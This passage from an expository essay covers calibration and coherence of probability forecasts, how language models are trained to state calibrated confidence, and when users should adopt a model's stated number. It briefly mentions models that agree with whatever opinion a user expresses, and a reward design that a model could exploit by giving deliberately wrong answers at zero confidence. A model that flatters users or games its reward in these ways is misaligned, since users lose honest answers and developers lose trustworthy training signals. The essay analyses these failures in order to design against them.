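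Suppose these are the ranges from 40 to 50 per cent and from 50 to 60 per cent. Measured against their shared edge of 50 per cent, the lower range has had six wet days too many and the upper three too few. The forecaster picks the lower range with probability 1/3 and the upper with probability 2/3. This is what happens to the sum of the squared errors, which starts at 6² + 3² = 45:

| Next day | Lower range picked (probability 1/3) | Upper range picked (probability 2/3) | Average change |
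|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 6.5² + 3² = 51.25 | 6² + 2.5² = 42.25 | +0.25 |
| Dry | 5.5² + 3² = 39.25 | 6² + 3.5² = 48.25 | +0.25 |

The probabilities are chosen so that the average change in the sum of squared errors is the same whether or not it rains, so the opponent cannot increase it by choosing the weather. For any pair of ranges, the sum grows by less than 1 a day on average. After 10,000 days it should be below 10,000, so the error in any one range will typically be no more than about 100 days, or 1 per cent of all days. Narrower ranges bring the stated probabilities closer to the frequencies.

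Foster and Vohra's forecaster needs to know the past outcomes but nothing about what causes rain, so a record of good calibration doesn't prove knowledge, even on a sequence that an opponent designed to be difficult. Its forecasts also aren't degrees of belief, because on the same evidence it might state 45 or 55 per cent depending on a random draw. By Oakes's result, no coherent distribution could generate forecasts with this guarantee of calibration, so a coherent forecaster is certain that it will be calibrated but may turn out not to be.

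Forecasters don't need to choose at random if the tester uses the fractional bins that Foster and Hart describe, in which a forecast of 49 per cent might count partly towards one bin and partly towards the next. A forecaster with a fixed rule can be calibrated on every sequence by this weaker standard, because a tiny change in the forecast no longer moves a whole day from one bin to another.

### Gaining calibration without losing expertise

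Foster and Hart take the refinement part of the Brier score to reflect a forecaster's expertise. They say that a forecaster "calibeats" an expert if the forecaster's Brier score is no worse than the refinement part of the expert's score.

Suppose an expert says 90 per cent on half of all days and 10 per cent on the other half, and it rains on 70 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second. The expert's Brier score is 0.04 for calibration plus 0.21 for refinement, or 0.25, which is no better than saying 50 per cent every day. A second forecaster can instead state how often it has rained so far on days when the expert gave the same figure as today. The second forecaster's figures approach 70 and 30 per cent, and their score approaches 0.21. Foster and Hart showed that this simple rule works for any sequence of outcomes, and that a more complicated rule with random choices also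 makes the second forecaster calibrated.

*Proper Calibeating* (revised June 2026) examines whether the guarantees for calibration and calibeating depend on squaring the errors. A forecaster who is calibrated under the Brier score, which squares them, is also calibrated under every bounded proper score, because the miscalibration penalty under such a score shrinks to zero whenever the Brier penalty does. Calibeating does not always carry over from one score to another, because two scores may rank forecasters' refinement differently.

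For example, two storm forecasters could both be perfectly calibrated. The first says 20 per cent on half the days and 80 per cent on the other half. The second says 0 per cent on a tenth of the days, 100 per cent on another tenth, and 50 per cent on the rest. The first has the better Brier score, 0.16 against 0.20. But someone who launches rockets only when the probability of a storm is below 5 per cent could never launch using the first forecaster's predictions, and could launch on a tenth of days using the second's. A score based on this decision could favour the second forecaster. Foster and Hart solve the problem with a procedure that keeps a separate record for each combination of the expert's forecast and its own.

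Foster and Hart also connect calibration to decisions. They consider people who always take the action that would be best if the forecast were true. These people's regret is how much more they could have gained by taking, for each stated probability, the best action given the observed frequency. Foster and Hart show that this regret equals the forecaster's calibration score under the scoring rule that the decision defines. Calibrated forecasts therefore leave people with no such regret in the long run, whatever they are deciding.

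### Forecasting without feedback

All these long-run guarantees depend on the forecaster learning the outcomes. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) examines coherent forecasters who don't learn them and who regard the events as exchangeable, meaning that the probability of any pattern of successes and failures depends only on how many there are of each. Such forecasters expect to be well calibrated if and only if they regard the events as independent.

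A small correlation is enough to make a large difference. Suppose a language model gives 70 per cent confidence to each of n answers, and the correlation between any two answers being right is ρ. The variance of the share of right answers is

0.7 × 0.3 × (1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ).

With 10,000 independent answers, the standard deviation of the percentage correct is about half a percentage point. If each pair of answers has a correlation of 0.05, it is about 10 points, and even a million answers would barely reduce it. A coherent model that assigns some probability to a shared flaw in its medical answers should therefore assign a substantial probability to being miscalibrated on them.

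Even unrelated questions can be correlated in this way. Dawid's examples are the height of the Eiffel Tower, the freezing point of mercury and the population of the Soviet Union. Someone who learns that most of their estimates were too low has reason to raise the rest, because the same person made them all. Michael Harrison argued in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* (1977) that people who are unsure of their own calibration will never regard two events as independent. A forecaster who has had no feedback can therefore coherently doubt their calibration and correct their numbers once the results give them more evidence.

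A coherent forecaster who gives 90 per cent to each of 100 claims must still expect 90 of them to be true on average, whether or not the claims are independent. The forecaster can expect to be miscalibrated, but not to be overconfident or underconfident on average. A language model that states 90 per cent confidence in every answer on a test, but predicts that only 80 per cent of those answers will be right, is therefore incoherent and should state a lower confidence.

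Many deployed language models are in this position. They answer questions in separate conversations, usually get no feedback on earlier answers, and aren't retrained by ordinary use. A coherent model of this kind would have no reason to be certain that it is calibrated. But a user can correct the model during a conversation, and a model that writes software can run tests on it before continuing. Delayed feedback also need not matter in the long run. If outcomes always arrive a week late, one can split the daily forecasts into seven series, each of which has feedback before its next forecast.

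### Whether a language model is a constructed system

Dawid said his dilemma would be harmless if the forecaster were a statistical system instead of a person. His example was a medical diagnosis program that its makers tune on one set of patients and apply to others. They modify or discard it when its predictions clearly conflict with the results. The makers never regarded the program as infallible, even though it may assign zero probability to its being miscalibrated.

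A language model fits this description in the most important respect. Its developers can doubt its stated confidence, compare it with outcomes, and retrain the model or adjust its numbers without being incoherent, because they are revising their opinion of the model in light of evidence. The changed model's probabilities may not follow from the old ones by conditionalization, but this is a problem only if we treat both versions as a single agent that should have planned its opinions in advance.

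If the developers automate the correction with a program that continually adjusts the model's confidence using new results, the model and the program together are also a forecaster. If their combined forecasts are coherent and involve no random choice, Oakes's proof applies to them too, and there are possible outcomes on which they are miscalibrated. The people in charge of the system therefore still have to watch its record and be willing to replace it.

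Dawid's comparison fits language models less well in two respects. First, his diagnostic program does one kind of task and turns symptoms into probabilities in a fixed way, while a language model answers questions on almost any subject, and irrelevant remarks in the prompt can change its probabilities. Developers who found that a model was calibrated on one set of medical questions would not know whether the result held for differently worded ones. Second, the makers of the diagnostic program find out what was wrong with their patients. Developers can likewise check a language model's answers to benchmark questions, but for most of the advice it gives in private conversations, nobody records whether it was right.

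## What correcting or training for one standard does to the other

When a language model's stated probabilities don't match outcomes or contradict each other, developers can adjust the numbers afterwards or train the model to state better ones. Adjusting the numbers to meet one standard can make them violate the other. Training that rewards accurate probabilities tends to help the model meet both standards, but it leaves some contradictions in place.

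### Recalibrating one probability at a time

Recalibration replaces each stated probability with the frequency observed when the system stated it before. Suppose a system is underconfident and its record fits the formula

f(p) = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²),

which squares the odds. Claims to which it gives 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1, prove true about 94 per cent of the time, or 16 to 1. The system then forecasts an election that one of three candidates must win.

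| Candidate | Stated | Recalibrated | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.155 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.059 | 0.08 |
| Total | 1 | 0.714 | 1 |

The stated probabilities were coherent, but the recalibrated ones are not, because they add up to about 0.714. If a ticket on each candidate pays 1 when that candidate wins, a bettor can buy all three for about 0.714 and collect 1 whoever wins. Dividing each number by 0.714 makes the total 1, but it also raises candidate A from 0.50 to 0.70, although the system's claims at 0.5 have come true half the time. Correcting an overconfident system causes the opposite problem. If the correction takes the square root of the odds, the three stated probabilities become 0.5, 0.396 and 0.333, which add up to about 1.23.

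The recalibrated numbers can't all match the frequencies in three-candidate elections like this one, because exactly one candidate wins each time. The formula can still fit the system's whole record, since most of the claims the system gave 0.3 may have come from yes-or-no questions. The recalibrated system would then be calibrated overall but not on these elections. The conflict arises even if an outsider makes the correction, so it is separate from Dawid's worry about forecasters who correct themselves.

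A developer who tested only claims and their negations would miss the problem, because f(p) + f(1 − p) is always 1. In fact, the only formula that keeps both pairs and triples coherent is the one that changes nothing. Take three exclusive options, one of which must be true, with probabilities p, q and 1 − p − q. If f keeps them coherent, then

f(p) + f(q) + f(1 − p − q) = 1.

Merging the first two options leaves a pair with probabilities p + q and 1 − p − q, so

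f(p + q) + f(1 − p − q) = 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives f(p + q) = f(p) + f(q). Setting p and q to 0 shows that f(0) = 0, so f(1) = 1. Ten tenths make 1, so f(0.1) is 0.1, and the same reasoning covers every fraction. Because f is never negative, it can't decrease as p grows, so f(p) = p for the numbers between fractions too. The proof needs both pairs and triples. A formula that turned every probability into 1/3 would keep triples coherent but not pairs.

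The proof applies only to formulas that treat each probability separately. One could instead square the three stated probabilities and divide each square by the sum of the squares, which gives 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. These add up to 1, but the result depends on how the question lists the options. If the options are "A" and "B or C", the stated probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and the same method leaves A at 0.5 instead of raising it to 0.658. Developers could avoid this by correcting the probabilities of the most detailed outcomes and adding them up to answer every other question. That requires a list of those outcomes, which nobody has for a language model that takes questions on any subject.

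### Making calibrated probabilities coherent

Correcting for coherence can also make calibration worse. Suppose a system judges 200 claims and, in separate conversations, their negations. For half the claims, it gives 0.7 to the claim and 0.5 to its negation. For the other half, it gives 0.5 and 0.3, respectively. In each half, 70 of the 100 claims are true.

This system is perfectly calibrated. Of the statements it gave 0.7, 70 per cent are true, and of those it gave 0.3, 30 per cent are. The statements it gave 0.5 are 100 claims, 70 of them true, and 100 negations, 30 of them true, so half are true. But the system is incoherent on every pair, since the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1.2 or 0.8 instead of 1.

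The nearest coherent probabilities are 0.6 for each claim and 0.4 for each negation. Switching to them raises the expected calibration error from zero to 0.10, because 70 per cent of the statements at 0.6 are true and 30 per cent of those at 0.4 are. The Brier score still improves from 0.23 to 0.22, as the accuracy argument for coherence guarantees. The correction separated two groups of statements that had both been given 0.5, one true 30 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent. Recalibrating 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.3 would then satisfy both standards, but only because the example consists entirely of pairs of a claim and its negation.

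Dragonevskiy tried this correction on a real model's output, in a single-author preprint that has had no outside review. The test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and 206 sets of related statements. Moving the model's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones raised the share of right answers on claims and their negations by 8.5 percentage points, to 61.2 per cent, but lowered it on pairs of differently worded versions of the same claim by 3.3 points, to 46.8 per cent. With so few statements, the 3.3-point drop could easily be due to chance.

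A real fall in the share of answers on the right side of 50 per cent would not contradict the accuracy argument, which concerns squared error. Suppose a model gives a true claim 0.6 in one wording and 0.2 in another. The nearest coherent answer is 0.4 for both. This correction reduces the summed squared error from 0.80 to 0.72, but it also moves the only answer that was above 50 per cent below it.

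### Scoring each question alone

Training changes the model itself, usually by scoring its answers one question at a time. If the scoring rule is proper and the model achieves the best possible score on every question using the same information, its probabilities will be coherent without further training. They will equal the frequencies in a single class of cases, and such frequencies always obey the probability axioms.

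A model whose probabilities differ from the true frequencies doesn't get a better Brier score for being coherent. Suppose it rains on half of all days like today. One model gives 0.7 to rain and 0.3 to no rain, while another gives 0.7 to both. Each probability is 0.2 from the true frequency, so each has an expected Brier score of 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. The models get the same score although only the first is coherent, because the score for rain doesn't depend on the probability the model gives to no rain.

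Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures of language models have this cause. For example, a model that agrees with whatever opinion the user expresses may give answers that look reasonable in each conversation, and the fault appears only when someone compares answers across conversations. They accept that ordinary training on enough data could make models consistent, but they think developers have nearly used up the data they can easily obtain while these failures persist.

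### Imitating authors who disagree

Even a model that achieves the best possible score can give the same claim different probabilities in different contexts. Language models begin their training by predicting text, and are usually scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to each token that came next, which is a proper score. Dragonevskiy considers a collection of texts by two authors who write equal amounts and tend to write in different styles. One always asserts a claim and the other always denies it.

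Suppose 80 per cent of the first author's texts are formal, and 80 per cent of the second author's are casual. A formal text then has an 80 per cent probability of being by the first author, so a perfect imitator gives the claim 0.8 in a formal conversation and 0.2 in a casual one. A bettor who sells a ticket at 0.8 and buys one at 0.2 gains 0.6 whether or not the claim is true. That gain is correct, but the preprint's theorem overstates the profit by a factor of two under its own measure, which divides the profit by the total stake. The stake here is two tickets, so the result should be 0.3.

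The imitator's 0.8 is a perfectly calibrated estimate of the probability that a writer of formal text will assert the claim. The contradiction appears when a user reads the number as the probability that the claim is true. Dragonevskiy accepts this and attributes the fault to the gap between imitating texts and answering questions. The preprint adds that no amount of data or scale would close the gap. That holds for a pure imitator, but developers also train chat models to give right answers.

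Scoring answers by their truth removes the problem for a model that can determine whether a claim is true, because it scores best by giving the same answer to the formal and casual wordings. A model that can't determine this can still score better by using style as a cue. If 80 per cent of the formally worded claims in its training questions were true and 20 per cent of the casual ones were, it would score best by giving probabilities of 0.8 for formal claims and 0.2 for casual ones. Those probabilities would mislead users whose choice of style had nothing to do with whether the claim was true.

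### Reinforcement learning with a Brier-type reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Developers often reward a right answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0, so guessing costs nothing and stated confidence has no effect. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier penalty from this reward. A model that states confidence q then receives

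1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q² if it is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

If a model states confidence q in an answer that has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p² − (q − p)². For any given answer, the model maximizes this reward by stating q = p, which gives p². Since p² grows with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The Brier penalty alone would not work, because a model could avoid it by giving answers certain to be wrong and stating 0 per cent confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic score brings this problem back, even when correct answers are also rewarded. A model whose best answer is 60 per cent likely to be right then expects 0.60 for correctness minus a penalty of about 0.67, or −0.07 in total, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0 per cent confidence earns 0.

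Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The last column shows the average calibration error on six other sets of questions.

| Training | Right answers | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error elsewhere |
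|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same reward minus the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The Brier penalty barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on this kind of question. Discrimination improved less. The trained model's Brier score was 0.21, compared with about 0.24 for stating 62 per cent for every answer. Asking the model trained only to give right answers to reason about its uncertainty lowered its calibration error just from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

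Damani and colleagues also tested a form of coherence that the reward did not target. They sampled several answers to each question, averaged the confidence the model stated in each distinct answer, and added up the averages. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 1. It was close to 1 on the kind of question used in training. On other questions it exceeded 1, though by less than for the model rewarded only for right answers. The total probably exceeded 1 because the model was much less well calibrated on those questions. If its confidence in every answer had matched that answer's probability of being right, the total could not have exceeded 1.

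In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews cites a similar result for forecasts. Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model according to how events turned out, and its answers to related questions became less exploitable, although the training did not aim at consistency. Rewarding accurate probabilities can therefore improve coherence more than the interventions that, according to Matta and colleagues, lowered only calibration error.

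In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer at confidence p and −p² for a wrong one, which is equivalent to Damani and colleagues' reward. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly to 35.8 per cent. At that accuracy, a constant confidence of 0.358 would have given a Brier score of about 0.23, so the model had learned to tell many of its right answers from its wrong ones.

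### Training on every confidence level at once

A model trained by reinforcement learning learns only from the confidence levels it states. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the probabilities the model gives to every level from 0 to 100 per cent. The penalty is the average Brier penalty over those levels, weighted by their probabilities. If a model has a 0.6 probability of writing "90%" and a 0.4 probability of writing "50%", and its answer is wrong, the penalty is 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.586. The expected penalty is lowest when the model always writes the level closest to its probability of being right.

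The method reduced average calibration error across five sets of questions from 0.277 to 0.108 for a Llama model and from 0.439 to 0.188 for a Ministral model, each with 8 billion parameters. A Qwen model improved less, from 0.378 to 0.287, and its error on school mathematics stayed at 0.130. The penalty for each question depends only on that question, so an incoherent model can reduce it only by becoming more accurate.

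Wang and colleagues show why training can fail when a model learns only from the confidence levels it states. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with Damani and colleagues' reward. Calibration error fell, but the model got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It kept stating a few high values, much as before training. Its accuracy was 39.1 per cent lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower.

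Their mathematical analysis traces this to the size of the training updates. The push towards a confidence level is the probability that the model states it, multiplied by how far its expected reward exceeds the average. Suppose the model's answer has a 30 per cent probability of being right, and the model writes either "90%" or "30%". Counting only the Brier penalty, the expected reward is −0.57 for "90%" and −0.21 for "30%". If the model writes "30%" half the time, the push towards it is 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09. If the model writes "30%" only 1 per cent of the time, the push is about 0.01 × 0.36 = 0.0036, which is about 25 times smaller, even though "30%" is the better report in both cases.

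Bunching also limits coherence. A model that almost never states less than 50 per cent will give three conflicting answers a total of more than 150 per cent whenever it produces all three. To reduce bunching, Wang and colleagues train the model on examples spread evenly over the confidence scale before reinforcement learning. The target for each example is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and 100 per cent if that answer was right, or 0 per cent if it was wrong. For a question the model gets right 60 per cent of the time, the targets are 80 per cent for right answers and 30 per cent for wrong ones. They report that this reduced calibration error and improved discrimination for five reinforcement-learning methods without a notable loss of accuracy.

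### Confidence as a willingness to answer

A test can reward well-judged confidence without asking for a number. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed putting an explicit confidence target t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

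p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p exceeds t. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points and the expected score is 4p − 3, so answering pays only above 75 per cent. Ghosh and colleagues' gamble, in which a wrong answer cost 2 points, amounts to a target of two thirds.

This gives confidence the kind of meaning Ramsey had in mind. Answering at a target of 0.75 risks 3 points to win 1, which is the same bet as paying $0.75 for a ticket that pays $1 if the answer is right. If a model answers a question at targets of 0.5 and 0.75 but declines at 0.9, where a wrong answer loses 9 points, its choices imply a confidence between 75 and 90 per cent. This holds only if the model is trying to maximise its expected points.

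At a single target of 0.75, a model that is 76 per cent confident and one that is 99 per cent confident should both answer, so the target can't distinguish them. Using every possible target leads back to Damani and colleagues' reward. Suppose a model states confidence q in its answer, and a ticket that pays $1 if the answer is right is offered at a random price t between $0 and $1. The model must buy the ticket whenever t is below q, so it gains 1 − t if it is right and loses t if it is wrong. Its average result over all prices is q − q²/2 if it is right and −q²/2 if it is wrong, which is half of that reward. Damani and colleagues' training therefore treats a stated confidence as the highest price at which the model will bet on its answer.

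Guo and colleagues trained another version of their model to write "uncertain" as a marker during its reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and none with it. If p is the probability of being right, the model earns an average of 7p − 2 points without the marker and 3.5p with it. Including the marker is better when p is below about 57 per cent, so the marker has a rough numerical meaning even though the model never states a number. Training raised the share of wrong answers that came with the marker from 38 to 59 per cent.

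Scores of this kind still treat every question separately. At a target of 0.75, a model that answers "rain" to one user and "no rain" to another is certain to earn 1 point and lose 3, for a total of −2. A right and a wrong answer to two unrelated questions also total −2, so the score adds no penalty for the contradiction itself.

### Penalties for incoherence

Andrews proposes penalising the contradiction directly. Developers would ask a model about a set of related events, and the penalty would be the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against its answers. They would not need to know which events happened, so they could generate as many questions as they liked. By de Finetti's theorem, answers with a penalty of zero would also pass every other test of coherence. Andrews and Sarkar suggest that rewarding whole sets of answers in this way could teach models to consider related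 events even when a user asks about only one.

Andrews describes a similar penalty applied to a model's choices. Researchers would ask the model to divide money among investments that pay out in different circumstances, and check whether any one set of probabilities and values could explain the division. This test could identify models whose stated probabilities are coherent but whose bets don't follow from them. Andrews also recommends comparing answers only within one assigned role, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that probabilities given in different roles should agree.

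A coherence penalty doesn't show which number is wrong. Suppose it rains on 70 per cent of days like today, and a model gives 0.7 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. Lowering the 0.6 to 0.3 would bring the penalty to zero, but so would lowering the 0.7 to 0.4, which would make a correct probability wrong. Andrews therefore presents coherence as an addition to other training.

Pres and colleagues propose a more general version, which adds a term for consistency between answers to the usual training objective. This term can cover logical relations, differently worded questions, or a model's descriptions of its own behaviour. They also treat calibration as consistency between a model's stated chance of answering a question correctly and its success rate over repeated attempts. Unlike most of their examples, this one requires someone to supply the right answers. They warn that a model might satisfy the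 consistency term by giving answers so cautious that they never conflict, and they cite work in which consistency training made models more likely to agree with users.

### What happened when one researcher trained for coherence

Dragonevskiy's experiments test these ideas on a small scale. The main ones used Qwen2.5-1.5B and templated statements, such as comparisons of river lengths. The control runs trained the model only on whether individual facts were true, using the logarithmic score, which is a proper score. Accuracy on new facts rose from 55 to 86 per cent, but the typical guaranteed loss on a claim and its negation also rose, from 0.237 to 0.331, which suggests that the model became less coherent.

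Adding a penalty for the bettor's profit cut that loss to 0.003. However, two of the four runs became uninformative, with accuracy no better than chance on questions that required a chain of comparisons. Dragonevskiy found that this happened when the model either gave every claim a probability of 0.5 or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but not with the facts. Keeping the training on individual facts in these runs did not prevent the damage.

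A larger experiment added a Brier penalty on statements whose truth was known, including negations and paraphrases. A later experiment on the same data tested the Brier penalty without the coherence penalty.

| Training on facts, plus | Loss on a claim and its negation | Profit across two question formats | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% |
| Brier penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 | Not quoted |
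| Brier and coherence penalties | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% |

The Brier penalty alone removed more than half of the incoherence between claims and their negations, but none between question formats. Adding the coherence penalty reduced both kinds of incoherence without lowering accuracy, and eight of the ten runs met the preprint's standard for stability. These results support training for both standards together, at least on simple statements. A similar experiment with Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another developer, gave comparable results, but one of four runs with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model collapsed at the original settings.

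A low incoherence score can also be misleading. Before any of this training, the larger Qwen model's median guaranteed loss on related statements in a single format was only 0.0001. But it gave most statements a probability close to 0 or 1, and its answers about mountain heights and river lengths often contradicted each other when the questions changed format.

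## When a listener should adopt the stated number

However developers train a system, its user ends up with a number, such as 70 per cent for rain tomorrow, and has to decide how confident to be. The simplest policy is to take the number at face value:

C(A | the system states x for A) = x.

Here A is the claim and C is the user's credence. The formula has the same form as Lewis's Principal Principle, with the system in place of chance. Philosophers call a source that a person treats this way an expert for that person, a usage that goes back to Haim Gaifman's *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* (1986).

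### The system in the place of chance

In *Have Your Cake and Eat It Too*, Vranas (2002) imagines a crystal ball that gives the chances of future events without error but cannot show the events themselves. If it gives a stock market crash an 80 per cent chance, its owner should be 80 per cent confident of a crash. A language model that puts 80 per cent on a crash resembles this ball, but the rule for adopting the model's number differs in almost every term from the rule for adopting the ball's.

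| | Principal Principle | Adopting a system's number |
|---|---|---|
| What the person learns | The chance of A is x | The system states x for A |
| Why the person should follow it | Any reasonable person would | The system has a good record on such questions |
| Evidence that blocks the rule | Evidence about A that doesn't work through its chance | Evidence about A that the system didn't use, or evidence that its numbers are wrong on such questions |
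| Settled facts | No help, because the chance is already 0 or 1 | The rule works as it does for future events |
| Numbers for related claims | Chances always fit together | The numbers may contradict each other |

Lewis holds that a person who knows the chance of rain is unreasonable to ignore it, but a listener may have no reason to trust a language model's probability of rain. Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) places sources on a scale from experts and gurus, who deserve complete deference, to fakes and fools, whom people should ignore, with ordinary advisers in between. The same system can be an expert on school mathematics and a poor adviser on medicine.

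The rule has one clear advantage over the Principal Principle in that it helps with settled facts, such as the lengths of the Danube and the Dnieper. If a user knows that the system is right about 70 per cent of the time when it states 70 per cent confidence on geography, the user has a good reason to adopt 0.7 as their own confidence in the river claim.

Unlike chances, an AI system's stated probabilities can be incoherent. If the system gives 0.7 to rain in one conversation and 0.6 to no rain in another, a user cannot coherently adopt both numbers, because they add up to more than 1. So nobody can treat the system as an expert on every claim unless its probabilities are coherent.

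Vranas's crystal ball sometimes also gives the chances of other events, and its owner should disregard them. A user shouldn't disregard a model's explanation so readily. If a model is 70 per cent confident that the Danube is the longer of two rivers "because it flows through Moscow", the user has a reason to distrust the 70 per cent, since the Danube doesn't flow through Moscow.

Vranas also defends a conditional version of the principle, under which someone who knows B, and knows that the chance of A given B is x, should have credence x in A. Users can do something similar by putting what they know into the prompt. If the system answers 0.7, then 0.8 after the user tells it that the barometer has fallen, the user can adopt 0.8. This works when the system lacked the information but is good at weighing it. If the system already had the information and weighed it badly, repeating it probably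 won't help.

### When the user knows more than the system allowed for

Suppose a system has stated 70 per cent confidence in each of 1,000 answers, and 700 were right. One hundred of the answers concerned events after its training data ended, and only 40 of those were right. It got 660 of the other 900 right, or about 73 per cent.

A user who knows only the system's overall record should adopt 0.7. A user who knows that the question is about an event after the end of the data should adopt 0.4 and, if there are only two possible answers, give a probability of 0.6 to the one the system rejected. A user who thinks the event is equally likely to fall before or after the end of the data should average the rates for the two periods, which gives about 0.57.

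The date of the event acts as inadmissible evidence here, but it differs from the evidence in Lewis's example. There, a witness reported how the coin had landed, which is evidence about the outcome. The date alone is not evidence about who won an election or a football match, but it changes how far a listener should trust the system's number. If the system had lowered its confidence to allow for the date, it would have stated 40 per cent for all of those answers, which is how often they were right, and the date would have given the listener no reason to depart from that number.

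Users can also have ordinary evidence about the outcome that the system didn't use. Suppose the system gives a probability of 0.7 that the home team won last night, and a friend says that it did. The friend is right about such things nine times in ten, whichever team wins. The friend is therefore nine times as likely to report a win if the team won as if it didn't, so the odds rise from 7 to 3 to 63 to 3, and the user's credence should be about 0.95. This calculation treats 0.7 as a good summary of the other evidence and assumes that the friend's mistakes are unrelated to the system's. If the friend got the result by asking the same system, the report adds no evidence.

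### Correcting a number by its record

The correction from 0.7 to 0.4 follows a rule that the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush proposed in *Second Guessing* (2009). Her main example is an eyewitness who is 95 per cent confident that John is the murderer, then learns from psychologists that confident eyewitnesses are right less often than they think. Let n be a person's credence in a claim q, and let z be the objective probability that q is true when the person believes it to degree n. Roush calls z the person's reliability, and her rule is to replace n with z. An underconfident person should therefore raise their credence, and someone whose n already equals z should keep it.

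She derives the rule from the Principal Principle. If a person believes q to degree n, and q has probability z when they do, then the probability of q is z, and their credence should be z too. The same reasoning applies to other people's beliefs. If Alice is 90 per cent confident of a claim, but such claims are true only half the time when she is that confident, a listener with no other evidence should have a credence of 0.5. A user should treat a language model's stated confidence in the same way.

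The derivation is weak where it moves from the source's reliability, which is the probability of q given that the source has a certain confidence, to the probability of q itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* point out that the first doesn't by itself imply the second. Roush gets from one to the other by assuming that, once the source has this confidence, the objective probability that it does is 1. But in Lewis's sense of chance, the chance that John is the murderer is either 0 or 1, so it cannot be 0.6, however unreliable eyewitnesses are. The reliability in this example therefore has to be something like a frequency among similar cases. That makes the rule a form of direct inference, and the user has to choose the class of cases with care.

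Roush says to use the most specific class whose features the person has reason to think relevant and for which they have data. She uses this rule to explain when to stop correcting. Suppose a user has corrected a stated 0.7 to 0.4. To correct the number again, the user needs a record of cases in which the system stated 0.7 and the user corrected it to 0.4. The user should not lower 0.4 to 0.25 because the system is right 25 per cent of the time when it states 0.4, since in this case it stated 0.7. Each further correction needs a narrower record of this kind, so there are usually too few data after a step or two.

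A person who applies the rule to their own beliefs seems to hold two credences in the same claim if they know exactly what their credences are and plan to replace 0.7 with 0.4 on noticing the 0.7. Roush accepts that her rule is coherent only for people who lack perfect knowledge of their own credences. A user correcting a language model avoids this conflict because one number is the model's and the other is the user's. *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (Roush 2017) extends the rule to people who are unsure of the reliability. They should average its possible values, weighted by how likely they think each one is, as they would with unknown chances.

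The rule fails when two reliable sources disagree. Roush considers two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill and get $43 and $45. If each friend is right 70 per cent of the time, the rule assigns a credence of 0.7 to each answer, although at most one can be correct. She concludes that the case as described is contradictory and that nobody can say what to believe without more information. The same problem arises when a user asks two language models the same question and gets different answers. The most useful information would be a record of earlier disagreements. If one model was right in 100 of 200 such cases, the other in 60 and neither in 40, the user should assign their answers credences of 0.5 and 0.3.

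### Whether reliability should replace the evidence

Roush's rule treats a mind like a measuring instrument. Roger White, in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), asked whether people should treat their own judgements this way, as well as other people's. He noted the uncomfortable consequence that someone who does so apparently cannot trust their own convictions over another person's without some prior reason to think themselves more reliable.

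*A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (Schoenfield 2015) discusses the general view that credence should equal expected reliability. In its main example, from Elga, a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Ground control then warns her that, at her altitude, lack of oxygen makes people get such calculations right only half the time. Calibrationists hold that her credence should fall to 0.5. They also require her to estimate her reliability without relying on the calculation. Otherwise she could reply that she does have enough fuel, that she concluded as much, and that she must therefore have calculated correctly this time.

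The strongest objection to basing confidence on expected reliability alone is that it makes it too easy to count as rational. A person could misread all the evidence, reasonably expect to be 95 per cent reliable, and count as rational in being 95 per cent confident of the wrong conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives an example from Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz. Anton and Ana study the same evidence, which Anton reads correctly and Ana doesn't, and both learn that people in their condition are right 60 per cent of the time. If only reliability matters, Anton should be 60 per cent confident of his conclusion and Ana 60 per cent confident of the opposite one, and they are equally rational.

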